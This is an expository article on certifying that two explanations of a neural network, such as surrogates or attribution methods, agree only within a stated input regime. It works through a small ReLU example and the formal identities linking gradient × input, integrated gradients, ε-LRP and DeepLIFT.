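# Certifying that two explanations of a neural network agree only within a tested regime

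## What it means for two explanations to agree only within limits

A neural network computes its output through many simple numerical units, usually too many for a person to follow. Researchers in explainable AI and interpretability therefore build explanations, which are simpler descriptions of what a network does or how it does it. Two explanations of the same network can match on every input checked and still differ on others. Certifying this limited agreement means stating on which inputs the explanations match and how closely, and supporting that statement with a proof or a test. If the claim is also that the explanations stop matching somewhere, the certificate has to include an input on which they differ.

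Explanations come in several forms. A surrogate is a simpler model used in place of the network to explain it. For example, a bank might train a small decision tree to copy the decisions of a neural network that scores loan applications. An attribution method assigns each input feature a share of the network's output. If an applicant scores 0.7, it might assign 0.5 to income and 0.2 to length of employment. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as the components in the language model GPT-2 small that supply "Mary" at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

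*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats all of these as surrogates in a broad sense, different as they look. On that view, an attribution is a small additive model of the network around one input, and a circuit is the network with everything outside the subgraph switched off. Each can be used to answer a declared set of questions about the network, and a discrepancy measure scores those answers. Two explanations can then be compared on the questions they have in common. The comparison is easiest to see with surrogates in the narrow sense, because their answers are numbers.

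### A network and two surrogates

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and write s for their sum. ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden units, which compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), and it outputs the difference:

N = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

The output is 0 while s is negative, rises in step with s from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on.

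Suppose an analyst has only seen inputs whose sum, s, lies between 0 and 1. The natural surrogate is a straight line, A = s. A colleague has also seen larger sums, has noticed that the output levels off, and proposes B = s − ReLU(s − 1). Neither has seen a negative sum.

| Input (x1, x2) | s | N | A | B | Difference between A and B | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
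| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For s between 0 and 1, the surrogates A and B both equal the network N. Above 1, B levels off as N does, while A keeps increasing, so at (1, 1) A gives 2 and both B and N give 1. For negative s, A and B agree exactly, but both differ from N.

### Agreement and fidelity

Agreement is how close two explanations are to each other, while fidelity is how close an explanation is to the network it explains. At (−1, 0), A and B agree perfectly, but both have poor fidelity.

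Fidelity does imply agreement. If A and B are each within some distance δ of the network's output at an input, they are within 2δ of each other there. A difference greater than 2δ therefore proves that at least one of them is more than δ from the network's output, but not which one. At (1, 1), the difference of 1 guarantees that at least one of the surrogates is off by at least 0.5, but only running the network reveals that all of the error is in A. Close agreement between A and B does not show whether either is close to the network's output.

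People still infer fidelity from agreement. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), which concerns surrogates for expensive simulators, argues that when several diverse surrogates independently converge in both predictions and explanations, they are very unlikely to have converged on the same artefact. This argument has some force if the surrogates are independent. A and B are not independent, since they share the term s because both analysts worked from data without negative sums. Surrogates fitted to the same data will often have this problem, however different their forms. The paper also tests fidelity by comparing the surrogates' outputs directly with the simulator's.

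Explanations can also agree because the network was trained to make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement between explanation methods a controllable parameter in training. This may well help people who use the explanations, since 84% of the practitioners interviewed in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had encountered disagreement in their daily work. But if a network was trained for agreement, that agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

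Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness, also called fidelity in the literature, as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. They show that established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The network N illustrates how measures can conflict. Suppose an explanation of its output at (1, 1) names x1 as the feature that matters, and deleting a feature means setting it to 0. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only x1 remains. The output stays at 1, the best possible result. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when x1 is deleted, with a larger fall being better. The output again stays at 1, because x2 is enough by itself, and this is the worst possible result. Fidelity is simpler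 to measure for A and B because their outputs are on the same scale as N's, so the error at an input is the absolute difference from N's output.

An explanation that is faithful to the network may also be wrong about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to regression networks and found that some tracked the network closely but did not reproduce its predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A certificate that two explanations agree therefore does not establish that either is faithful to the network or correct about the data.

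### The two parts of the claim

"A and B agree only on these inputs" combines two statements of different logical form. Call the set of inputs for which someone claims agreement the regime, R, and the largest difference that still counts as agreement the tolerance, ε. The statements are:

- for every input x in R, |A(x) − B(x)| ≤ ε;
- for at least one input x outside R, |A(x) − B(x)| > ε.

The statement about the regime is universal, since it says that the difference between the explanations stays within the tolerance for every input in R. One input in R where the difference exceeds the tolerance is a counterexample and refutes it. The statement about the outside is existential, so it is proved by finding one input outside R, called a witness, where the difference exceeds the tolerance. Because counterexamples and witnesses are both inputs where the difference exceeds the tolerance, one search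 procedure can look for both.

If R contains infinitely many inputs, a thousand matching samples do not prove the universal statement. Likewise, a thousand failed attempts to find a witness do not refute the existential statement. In the running example, suppose R is the set of inputs for which s lies between 0 and 1, and ε is 0. Algebra then proves the universal statement, because ReLU(s − 1) is 0 whenever s ≤ 1, so B = s = A. The input (1, 1) is a witness for the existential statement. Networks of realistic size need dedicated programs to prove anything over a whole region.

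*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method for replacing an ensemble of decision trees with a smaller one that makes the same predictions on every input. The algorithm proposes a candidate, searches for a counterexample (an input where the candidate and the original differ), adds that input to its constraints, and repeats until no counterexample exists. Each counterexample rules out a candidate, but only the final search, which has to be exhaustive, establishes equivalence.

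The two-part claim also becomes easier to satisfy as the regime shrinks. If A and B agree throughout R, they agree throughout any part of R, and a witness outside R is also outside that part. At the extreme, R could be a single input on which two otherwise unrelated explanations happen to agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a related result about fidelity: removing questions from the declared set never shrinks the set of explanations that answer all the remaining questions correctly. How much a claim of limited agreement tells us therefore depends mostly on the size and relevance of its regime.

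### Three readings of "only"

In ordinary usage the word "only" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters here because different readings call for different evidence.

On the weakest reading, the open reading, someone has established that the explanations agree inside the regime and knows nothing about the rest. This requires only the universal statement and is compatible with A and B being the same function everywhere, since "only" describes the extent of the evidence. Some guarantees deliberately leave the remaining inputs open. The survey of combinatorial optimization reports work on tree ensembles that requires the simplified model to match the original only on plausible inputs, or only where the original is also highly confident.

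The limited reading adds that the two explanations differ somewhere outside the tested regime. A single input where they differ is enough to prove this, and (1, 1) is such an input for A and B. It doesn't show where the agreement stops, because it would prove the difference equally well if the two surrogates matched up to s = 1.9.

The maximal reading is much more demanding. It holds that the regime is the largest set on which the two explanations agree, so the evidence must show that every input inside stays within the tolerance and every input outside exceeds it. The maximal reading is false for the regime between s = 0 and s = 1, because A and B also agree at (−1, 0), which lies outside it. The largest set on which they agree exactly is s ≤ 1, since above 1 they differ by s − 1. This differs from the set where either surrogate is right, because A matches the network exactly when s lies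 between 0 and 1, and B matches it whenever s is at least 0.

"Largest" can also mean largest within some family of regions, which is a weaker claim. For example, suppose the family is the squares in which both inputs run from 0 to t. A and B agree on the whole square when t is at most 0.5, and any bigger square has a witness at its far corner, (t, t). The square with t = 0.5 is therefore the largest in the family, even though A and B also agree at many points outside it. This weaker claim requires a witness in every larger member of the family, but it doesn't settle whether A and B agree at other inputs outside the region.

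An experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) separates the readings in a less artificial setting. It involves two rules for labelling a string of parentheses as true or false. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the rules gave identical labels on all of them, which is enough for the open reading. The rules disagree on the string "())(", which has equal counts but bad nesting, so it is a witness and supports the limited reading. If the regime consists of all strings that satisfy both rules or neither, the maximal reading is also true, because every remaining string has equal counts and bad nesting, so the rules label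 it differently. If the regime is only the million strings in the training set, the maximal reading fails, because the rules also agree on many strings outside that set.

### Why the limits matter for prediction

Many uses of an explanation involve inputs that nobody has examined yet. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who looks for the spurious feature behind an error. The clinician wants to rely on the model for the next patient, and the developer wants a fix that holds for future inputs.

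At (1, 1), surrogate A predicts that the network will output 2, while B predicts 1. No amount of data with s between 0 and 1 could show which surrogate to choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, observed simplified versions of language models losing fidelity in this way. The choice of explanation also matters in the parentheses experiment, where Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, all at least 99% accurate on held-out strings like those in training. On strings with equal counts but bad nesting, one group of networks followed the counting rule, another followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first symbol.

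A user can detect some errors by comparing explanations A and B on a new input. If they differ by more than the tolerance, at least one has a fidelity error of more than half the tolerance, and the user should consult the network. If they match, the choice between them makes little difference to the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong, as it is for every negative s.

Li and colleagues compare what users need to the engineering tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the edge cases where it may fail. There is some evidence that looking inside a network helps predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings if they had attention heads (components that weigh the positions of a string against each other) that tracked nesting on familiar ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly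 Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the mechanism a language model uses to solve a task on familiar inputs, then predicts whether its answer to a new input will be correct by checking whether the same mechanism operates there. Even so, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability. Until that changes, a user who applies an explanation outside its tested regime needs new evidence about the network there, beyond the agreement found inside the regime.

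## Stating the claim: what is compared, how closely, and on which inputs

The claim that A and B agree wherever s lies between 0 and 1 involves four choices: what to compare (numerical outputs), how to measure the difference (absolute value), what tolerance to allow (0), and which inputs to include (a region of the input plane). A certificate has to state all four, because changing any of them can make a true claim false.

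### What is compared

Comparisons are usually made between outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) separates measures of functional similarity, which compare two networks' outputs, from measures of representational similarity, which compare their internal activations. Many functional measures need only inputs and outputs. However, similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations, so a claim about outputs doesn't extend to the inside of the network.

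If the network is a classifier, the comparison may involve only the predicted class. The running example becomes a classifier if we treat each function's output as the score for a class "high" and 1 minus the output as the score for a class "low". The predicted class is then "high" whenever the output exceeds 0.5. For A, B and N, this happens exactly when s exceeds 0.5, so all three predict the same class on every input in the plane, even though A's output can be arbitrarily far from N's.

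With more than two classes, how the comparison treats errors also matters. Error consistency starts from the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) instead argues that a similarity measure should count different wrong predictions as a disagreement. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog", while one surrogate predicts "cat" and another predicts "fox". Neither surrogate matches the network, and they also disagree with each other.

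Attributions can be compared as vectors or as rankings. For the loan applicant who scores 0.7, one method might attribute 0.5 to income and 0.2 to length of employment, while another attributes 0.4 and 0.3. The rankings match, but each attribution differs by 0.1. If the first method instead gave 0.36 and 0.34 and the second gave 0.34 and 0.36, the vectors would be much closer, but the rankings would be reversed.

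A claim can also concern responses to interventions, and tests of internal mechanism depend on comparing these responses. Patching replaces the activations of chosen components with other values, such as zero. Setting the term ReLU(s − 1) to zero at the input (1, 1) raises the outputs of both N and B from 1 to 2. Surrogate A has no such term, so the comparison isn't defined for it until someone decides which part of A corresponds to that term.

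### Distance and tolerance

The natural distance between single numbers is the absolute difference, but there are several distances between vectors. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) defines approximate equivalence using any of three: the sum of the absolute differences (L1), the Euclidean distance (L2) or the largest single difference (L∞). The paper gives the score vectors (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) as an example of two classifiers that order the classes identically. The L1 distance between these vectors is 0.2, the L2 distance is about 0.12 and the L∞ distance is 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.15, the two classifiers agree on this input under L2 and L∞ but not under L1.

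The scale on which outputs are compared matters as much as the distance between them. Classifiers usually compute raw scores called logits and convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of (3, 1) and (103, 101) give identical probabilities, although each logit differs by 100. Two outputs can therefore agree within a tolerance of 0.1 as probabilities but not as logits.

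### The regime

A finite list of inputs is the easiest regime to handle, because someone can run both explanations on every input. The resulting claim involves no inference but covers only those inputs.

A distribution describes how often different inputs occur, so it supports claims about averages and proportions. Suppose x1 and x2 vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Their sum is at most 1 with probability 0.5, so A and B agree exactly half the time, and the average difference between them is 1/6. If x1 and x2 instead vary between 0 and 0.5, the same A and B always agree. Klabunde and colleagues warn that in real networks, too, high similarity on a given set of inputs may only mean that those inputs are easy to classify, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences.

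A claim about a continuous region covers every input in it, including rare ones. On the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 1, the largest difference between A and B is 1, at the corner (1, 1). Many regions in the literature are balls around a known input. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) compares networks with copies that use lower numerical precision. It takes the largest difference in any logit over all inputs within a distance ρ of a chosen point.

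The network's output can also define the regime. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) requires two networks to predict the same class only on inputs where the reference network gives some class at least a chosen probability. Checking whether a new input belongs to such a regime requires running the reference network on it.

### ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence

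Let f and g be functions that each give a score to every class. They are ε-equivalent on a regime R if, for every input in R, their scores for each class differ by at most ε. This definition uses the L∞ distance, and other distances give analogous definitions. The functions are Top-1 equivalent on R if they rank the same class first on every input in R, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) consider ε-equivalence particularly suitable for regression and Top-1 equivalence especially useful for classification. They require the difference to be strictly less than ε, which matters only when the largest difference is exactly ε.

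Neither property implies the other. A and N are Top-1 equivalent on the whole plane but not ε-equivalent there for any ε, because A keeps growing and N does not.

Two surrogates can also be ε-equivalent and still predict different classes. Suppose a third analyst proposes the surrogate C = 0.98s. For s between 0 and 1, C is within 0.02 of A, so the two are ε-equivalent with ε = 0.02. At s = 0.505, however, A outputs 0.505 and predicts "high", while C outputs about 0.495 and predicts "low". When Teuber, Kern and colleagues compared real networks that recognise handwritten digits with copies from which 5% of the units had been removed, the verdicts on ε-equivalence and on matching predictions also differed for some input regions.

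Two functions with close scores also rank the same class first if the margin, the gap between a function's highest and second-highest class scores, is large enough. Suppose f ranks class a first with margin m, and every score of g is within ε of the corresponding score of f. Then g's score for a is at least f's score for a minus ε, and g's score for any rival is at most f's score for that rival plus ε. Class a therefore leads every rival in g by at least m − 2ε, so g also ranks a first if m is greater than 2ε.

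For A and C the bound 2ε is 0.04. The margin of A is |2s − 1|, which exceeds 0.04 when s is below 0.48 or above 0.52, so the two surrogates must predict the same class there. Between those values the bound does not rule out disagreement, but the surrogates disagree only for s between 0.5 and about 0.51. At s = 0.49, for example, the margin is 0.02 and both predict "low".

*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) derives the same condition for class probabilities, again for a network and a lower-precision copy. The argument works for either logits or probabilities, as long as the margin and the tolerance use the same scale. It also explains why inputs that the network classifies confidently make a convenient regime. If a network gives one class a probability of at least 90%, every other class has at most 10%, so the top logit leads by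 at least ln 9, or about 2.2. Any surrogate whose logits are all within 1 of the network's must then predict the same class.

### Combining what is known about each surrogate

Two surrogates that are each within δ of the network are within 2δ of each other, and the same reasoning covers unequal errors. At any input,

A − B = (A − N) + (N − B).

If surrogate A is within 0.03 of the network and surrogate B is within 0.05, they are within 0.08 of each other, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. No smaller bound is possible in general, since one surrogate may be too high and the other too low. Both error bounds must hold at the same input, so this result applies only where the regimes of the two fidelity claims overlap.

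Agreement alone does not establish fidelity, as the negative sums showed. But if surrogate A is known to be within δ of the network and surrogate B is within ε of A, then B is within δ + ε of the network.

Tolerances add up along a chain of comparisons. With a tolerance of 0.1, an output of 0 agrees with 0.1, and 0.1 agrees with 0.2, but 0 and 0.2 differ by more than the tolerance. Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that approximate equivalence may therefore not be transitive, whereas Top-1 equivalence always is. If ten successive versions of a surrogate each stay within 0.01 of the one before, the last is only guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the original.

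For predicted classes, disagreement is measured by counting inputs instead. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, A's class differs from the network's on 20 and B's on 30, which are mismatch rates of 2% and 3%. Wherever A and B predict different classes, at least one of them must differ from the network. They therefore disagree on at most 50 inputs, or 5%, and reach that limit only if their mismatches with the network never fall on the same input. This is an instance of the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A and B also disagree on at least 10 inputs, or 1%, because A matches the network on at least 10 of the 30 inputs where B does not.

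Agreement between two surrogates doesn't imply that they match the network when the outputs are classes, either. Two copies of a surrogate that gets the network's class wrong on 40% of inputs never disagree with each other. The sum of two surrogates' error rates limits how often they disagree only if both rates refer to the same inputs. If one analyst measured 2% on last year's loan applications and another measured 3% on this year's, the surrogates could disagree on more than 5% of either year's applications.

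### Close values do not fix gradients

Many attribution methods use the gradient, which is made up of the rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes. It is tempting to assume that two functions with nearly equal outputs also have nearly equal gradients. Take A = x1 + x2 and add a small ripple:

D = x1 + x2 + 0.01·sin(1000·x1)

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so D is within 0.01 of A on every input in the plane. But the derivative of the ripple with respect to x1 is 10·cos(1000·x1), so D's derivative with respect to x1 varies between −9 and 11, while A's is always 1. A gradient-based attribution for D may therefore assign x1 a strong positive effect at one input and a strong negative effect at another about 0.003 away.

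Checking more points does not solve this. The ripple is exactly zero whenever x1 is a multiple of π/1000, so A and D have identical values at infinitely many points, but their derivatives differ by 10 at each one. Srinivas explains in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that, in general, two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients, and recommends constraining models during training to be as smooth as possible.

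If two functions of one variable are close in value and their difference is smooth, calculus limits how far their derivatives can differ. Let h be the difference between the functions, and suppose that |h| is at most ε and that the second derivative of h is at most L in absolute value. Over a step of length t, h changes by t times its derivative, with an error of at most Lt²/2. Since h can't change by more than 2ε, its derivative is at most 2ε/t + Lt/2 in absolute value, for any step that stays inside the region. This bound is smallest at t = 2√(ε/L), where it equals 2√(εL). With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the two derivatives are within 0.2 of each other, provided the region leaves room for a step of 0.2. For the ripple, L is 10,000 and the bound is 20, which is too loose to be useful.

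ReLU functions have kinks, where the second derivative does not exist, so the bound doesn't apply across them. At s = 1.01, just past the kink, A outputs 1.01 and B outputs 1. The gradient there is (1, 1) for A and (0, 0) for B, so judged by gradient, both features matter to A and neither matters to B, although the outputs differ by only 0.01.

Two functions can also have the same gradient everywhere but different values, as s and s + 5 do. Outputs and gradient-based attributions need separate certificates unless the functions have a known limit on their curvature.

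### A high score can hide a loose tolerance

Instead of a tolerance, many reports of fidelity give a single score. The study of linear surrogates by Eshbaugh shows what such a score can leave out. It uses R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. The study's linearity score, λ, is the R² of the best linear surrogate g when it predicts the outputs of the network f:

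λ(f) = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a small ReLU network, a baseline linear model fitted directly to the data, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. On a noisy synthetic curve, x·sin(x), the network reached an R² of 0.98 on the data, and both linear models scored about −0.01. The linearity score was also −0.01, as expected for a function that no straight line fits.

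The result on medical insurance costs is more troubling. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was high (λ = 0.92), but it predicted the real costs less well than the baseline did, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.78. The network's own R² was 0.87. A user who wanted a linear model of insurance costs would have done better with the baseline, which didn't use the network.

Part of the explanation is that a fit of 0.92 still leaves 8% of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between surrogate and network is therefore √0.08, or about 28% of the standard deviation of those outputs. The network's own typical error is √0.13, or about 36% of the standard deviation of the costs. The surrogate's gap is not small compared with the network's error, and it was large enough to eliminate the network's advantage over the baseline.

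In the third experiment, Eshbaugh changed the regime by training on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range, then testing on held-out data from that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. The fidelity score λ was 0.289 in the lowest tenth and about 0.65 in both the middle range and the highest tenth. Despite these nearly equal scores, the network predicted better in the middle range, where the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger, and the surrogate predicted better in the highest tenth, where its typical error was 0.086 smaller. The networks were small and the surrogates were all linear, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

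### Average, high-quantile and worst-case claims

The linearity score averages over inputs, and an average can be small even when a few differences are large. Suppose an analyst compares A and B on 20 inputs. On 17 of them, s is at most 1 and the difference is 0. On the other three, s is 1.1, 1.2 and 2, so the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the claim that A and B agree on average passes, because the mean difference is 0.065, but the claim that they agree on every input fails, because two of the differences exceed 0.1.

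| Quantity | Value | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.065 | Yes |
| 90% quantile (18 of the 20 differences are no larger) | 0.1 | Yes |
| 95% quantile (19 of the 20 are no larger) | 0.2 | No |
| Largest difference | 1 | No |

A worst-case claim implies the others at the same tolerance. An average limits how often large differences can occur. By Markov's inequality, if the average is 0.065, at most 6.5% of inputs can have a difference of 1 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.065. A quantile does not limit the size of the differences beyond it. If the largest difference were 1,000 instead of 1, both quantiles in the table would stay the same, while the average would rise to about 50.

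The right claim depends on who the error affects. A bank that uses a surrogate to forecast the average score of next month's applicants can rely on a claim about average error. An applicant who receives an explanation for a rejection needs a claim that covers their own input. A claim about the 95% quantile may not, because their input could be among the other 5%.

The average score difference can still bound how often two functions predict different classes if the margins are known. Liu and Zhu combine the margin condition with the union bound and Markov's inequality. For any positive t, if the functions predict different classes for an input, then either the first function's margin there is at most 2t or some class score differs by at least t. Let D be the largest difference in any class score for an input, averaged over inputs. The mismatch rate is then at most the share of inputs with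 margins up to 2t, plus D/t. For example, if D is 0.001 and 4% of inputs have margins of at most 0.1, then t = 0.05 gives a bound of 4% + 2% = 6%. Every t gives a valid bound, so an analyst who knows the distribution of margins can try several and keep the smallest.

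## Deriving agreement from the definitions of attribution methods

In this section, the two explanations are attributions of the same network's output, compared by their L∞ distance. If both attribution methods reduce to the same formula under some condition, they agree on every input where the condition holds, without any need for testing. The condition then defines the regime.

### Six methods

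Let f be the output to explain, such as the score for one class, and let x be an input with features x_i. Gradient × input multiplies each feature by the rate at which the output changes with it:

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, evaluated at x.

Integrated gradients replaces this single gradient with an average. It needs a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of information and is often all zeros, and it averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x:

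(x_i − b_i) · (average of ∂f/∂x_i between b and x).

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

ε-LRP, short for layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, to get a number z, then applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU. ε-LRP divides the output among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributes to z, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the features. The bias counts towards z, so it can absorb part of the output. The ε in the name is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not a tolerance.

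DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it divides up the difference between the output and its baseline value. Its Rescale rule splits each unit's change from baseline among the unit's inputs, in proportion to how far each input moved z from its baseline value, z̄.

LIME makes many copies of the input with some features set to zero. It then fits a linear model to the network's outputs on these copies, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies.

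### Identities and the assumptions behind them

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are equivalent to gradient × input with a different slope at each unit. The ordinary gradient uses the derivative φ′(z), and ε-LRP uses φ(z)/z. DeepLIFT uses (φ(z) − φ(z̄))/(z − z̄) and multiplies the resulting gradient by x_i − b_i instead of x_i. So if the baseline is zero, methods whose slopes are equal at every unit give the same attributions.

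For a ReLU unit, φ(z)/z equals the derivative: both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, with or without biases. The proof treats the stabilising constant as zero. In the running example at (0.4, 0.4), a constant of 0.01 lowers the ε-LRP attributions from 0.4 to about 0.39, so in practice the two methods agree only to within a small tolerance.

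The agreement between gradient × input and ε-LRP fails for other activation functions. For a single tanh unit with z = x = 2, gradient × input gives 0.14 and ε-LRP gives 0.96. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio φ(z)/z grows without bound in magnitude as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions in sigmoid networks.

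Integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number t also multiplies each first-layer unit's pre-activation z by t, so z keeps its sign and the unit's output grows by the same factor. The same is then true of each later layer, so the same units are active at every point between zero and x. The gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which units are active, so it is constant between these points, and its average, which integrated gradients multiplies by the input, equals its value at x. The only exceptions are inputs where some z is exactly 0 and the gradient may not exist.

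DeepLIFT also agrees with them under the same conditions. If there are no biases and φ(0) = 0, a zero baseline makes z̄ equal to 0 in every unit, so DeepLIFT's slope becomes φ(z)/z, the slope of ε-LRP. All four methods therefore coincide in ReLU networks without biases, at any depth. If the units are tanh instead, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT still agree with each other but not with gradient × input.

DeepLIFT also equals integrated gradients in any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, whatever its biases. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline at a constant rate, z in each hidden unit also changes at a constant rate, from z̄ to its final value. The average of φ′ along the path is therefore the change in φ divided by the change in z, which is DeepLIFT's slope.

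Whether a network has biases depends partly on how the features are encoded. If a bank subtracts the average income from each applicant's income, a network that has no biases when it takes the shifted incomes has a bias when rewritten to take the original ones. A certificate that relies on the absence of biases therefore has to include the encoding.

### Where the running example splits

The network N = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂, has a bias of −1 in its second hidden unit. At (0.4, 0.4), s is 0.8, so that unit is inactive. The gradient is (1, 1) there and everywhere on the line from zero, so gradient × input and integrated gradients both give (0.4, 0.4). ε-LRP and DeepLIFT also give (0.4, 0.4).

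At (0.8, 0.8), s is 1.6 and both units are active. Their slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero, and gradient × input and ε-LRP both give (0, 0). On the path from zero, the gradient is (1, 1) until s reaches 1, 62.5% of the way, so integrated gradients assigns each feature 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. In DeepLIFT, the first unit has slope 1. The second unit's z moves from −1 to 0.6 while its output rises from 0 to 0.6, so its slope is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Each feature again gets 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5, as the identity for one hidden layer requires.

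The output at (0.8, 0.8) is 1, and gradient × input attributes none of it to the features. Under ε-LRP, the first hidden unit contributes 1.6 to the output and passes 0.8 to each feature. The second contributes −0.6 and passes −0.8 to each feature and +1 to its bias. Each feature's total is therefore 0, and the bias receives the entire output. If the bias were −c instead of −1, with c positive, the output would level off at c. For s above c, integrated gradients would give each feature x_i · c/s and gradient × input would still give 0, so the difference between the two methods shrinks to zero as c does.

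The identity for networks without biases does not cover N, yet the methods agree on half the plane. Agreement requires that no unit switches on or off between zero and x, which is true whenever s is below 1. (The lines s = 0 and s = 1 are excluded because the gradient doesn't exist there.) For s above 1, integrated gradients gives (x1/s, x2/s) and gradient × input gives (0, 0). Since x1 and x2 add up to s, at least one of those shares is 0.5 or more. For any tolerance below 0.5, the two methods therefore agree when s is below 1 and disagree at every input where s is above 1, so the maximal reading of "only" is true.

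### Why DeepLIFT and integrated gradients come apart

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can disagree on networks that multiply activations together, such as LSTMs, which process text and other sequences and use multiplication to control what they retain. Ancona and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), which equals 2 at (2, 2). Integrated gradients from zero gives (1.5, 0.5), which sums to the output. Their formulation of DeepLIFT keeps the ordinary gradient of the multiplication, so it multiplies the change in each factor by the final value of the other. This gives (2, 2), which sums to twice the output. Integrated gradients avoids this double counting because each factor is smaller than its final value for most of the path.

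A second hidden layer is enough to separate the methods even without multiplication. Take the function

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 − 1)

at (3, 2), where its value is 3. Integrated gradients gives (1.8, 1.2). In DeepLIFT the inner unit has slope 2/3 and the outer unit 3/4, so x1 gets 3 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1.5 and x2 gets 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Both answers are complete, but DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of the two units, while integrated gradients averages the product of their slopes. In their experiments, Ancona and colleagues found the two methods highly correlated except where features interacted through multiplication. DeepLIFT may therefore be a good approximation to integrated gradients in a deep network, but a certificate can't derive that from the definitions.

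### Eight methods as local approximations

LIME and SmoothGrad have no place in this comparison of slopes. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an account that covers them. Local function approximation chooses a neighbourhood, meaning a distribution of perturbed copies of x, and a loss that measures how badly a simple model g matches f. The explanation is the g with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood. They show that eight methods are instances of this, all with linear g:

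| Method | Neighbourhood of x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| Integrated gradients | x times one random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | The same, as the factor's range shrinks towards 1 | Gradient matching |
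| LIME | Features kept or set to zero, with copies near x weighted more | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Features kept or set to zero, with weights that yield Shapley values | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero at a time | Squared error |

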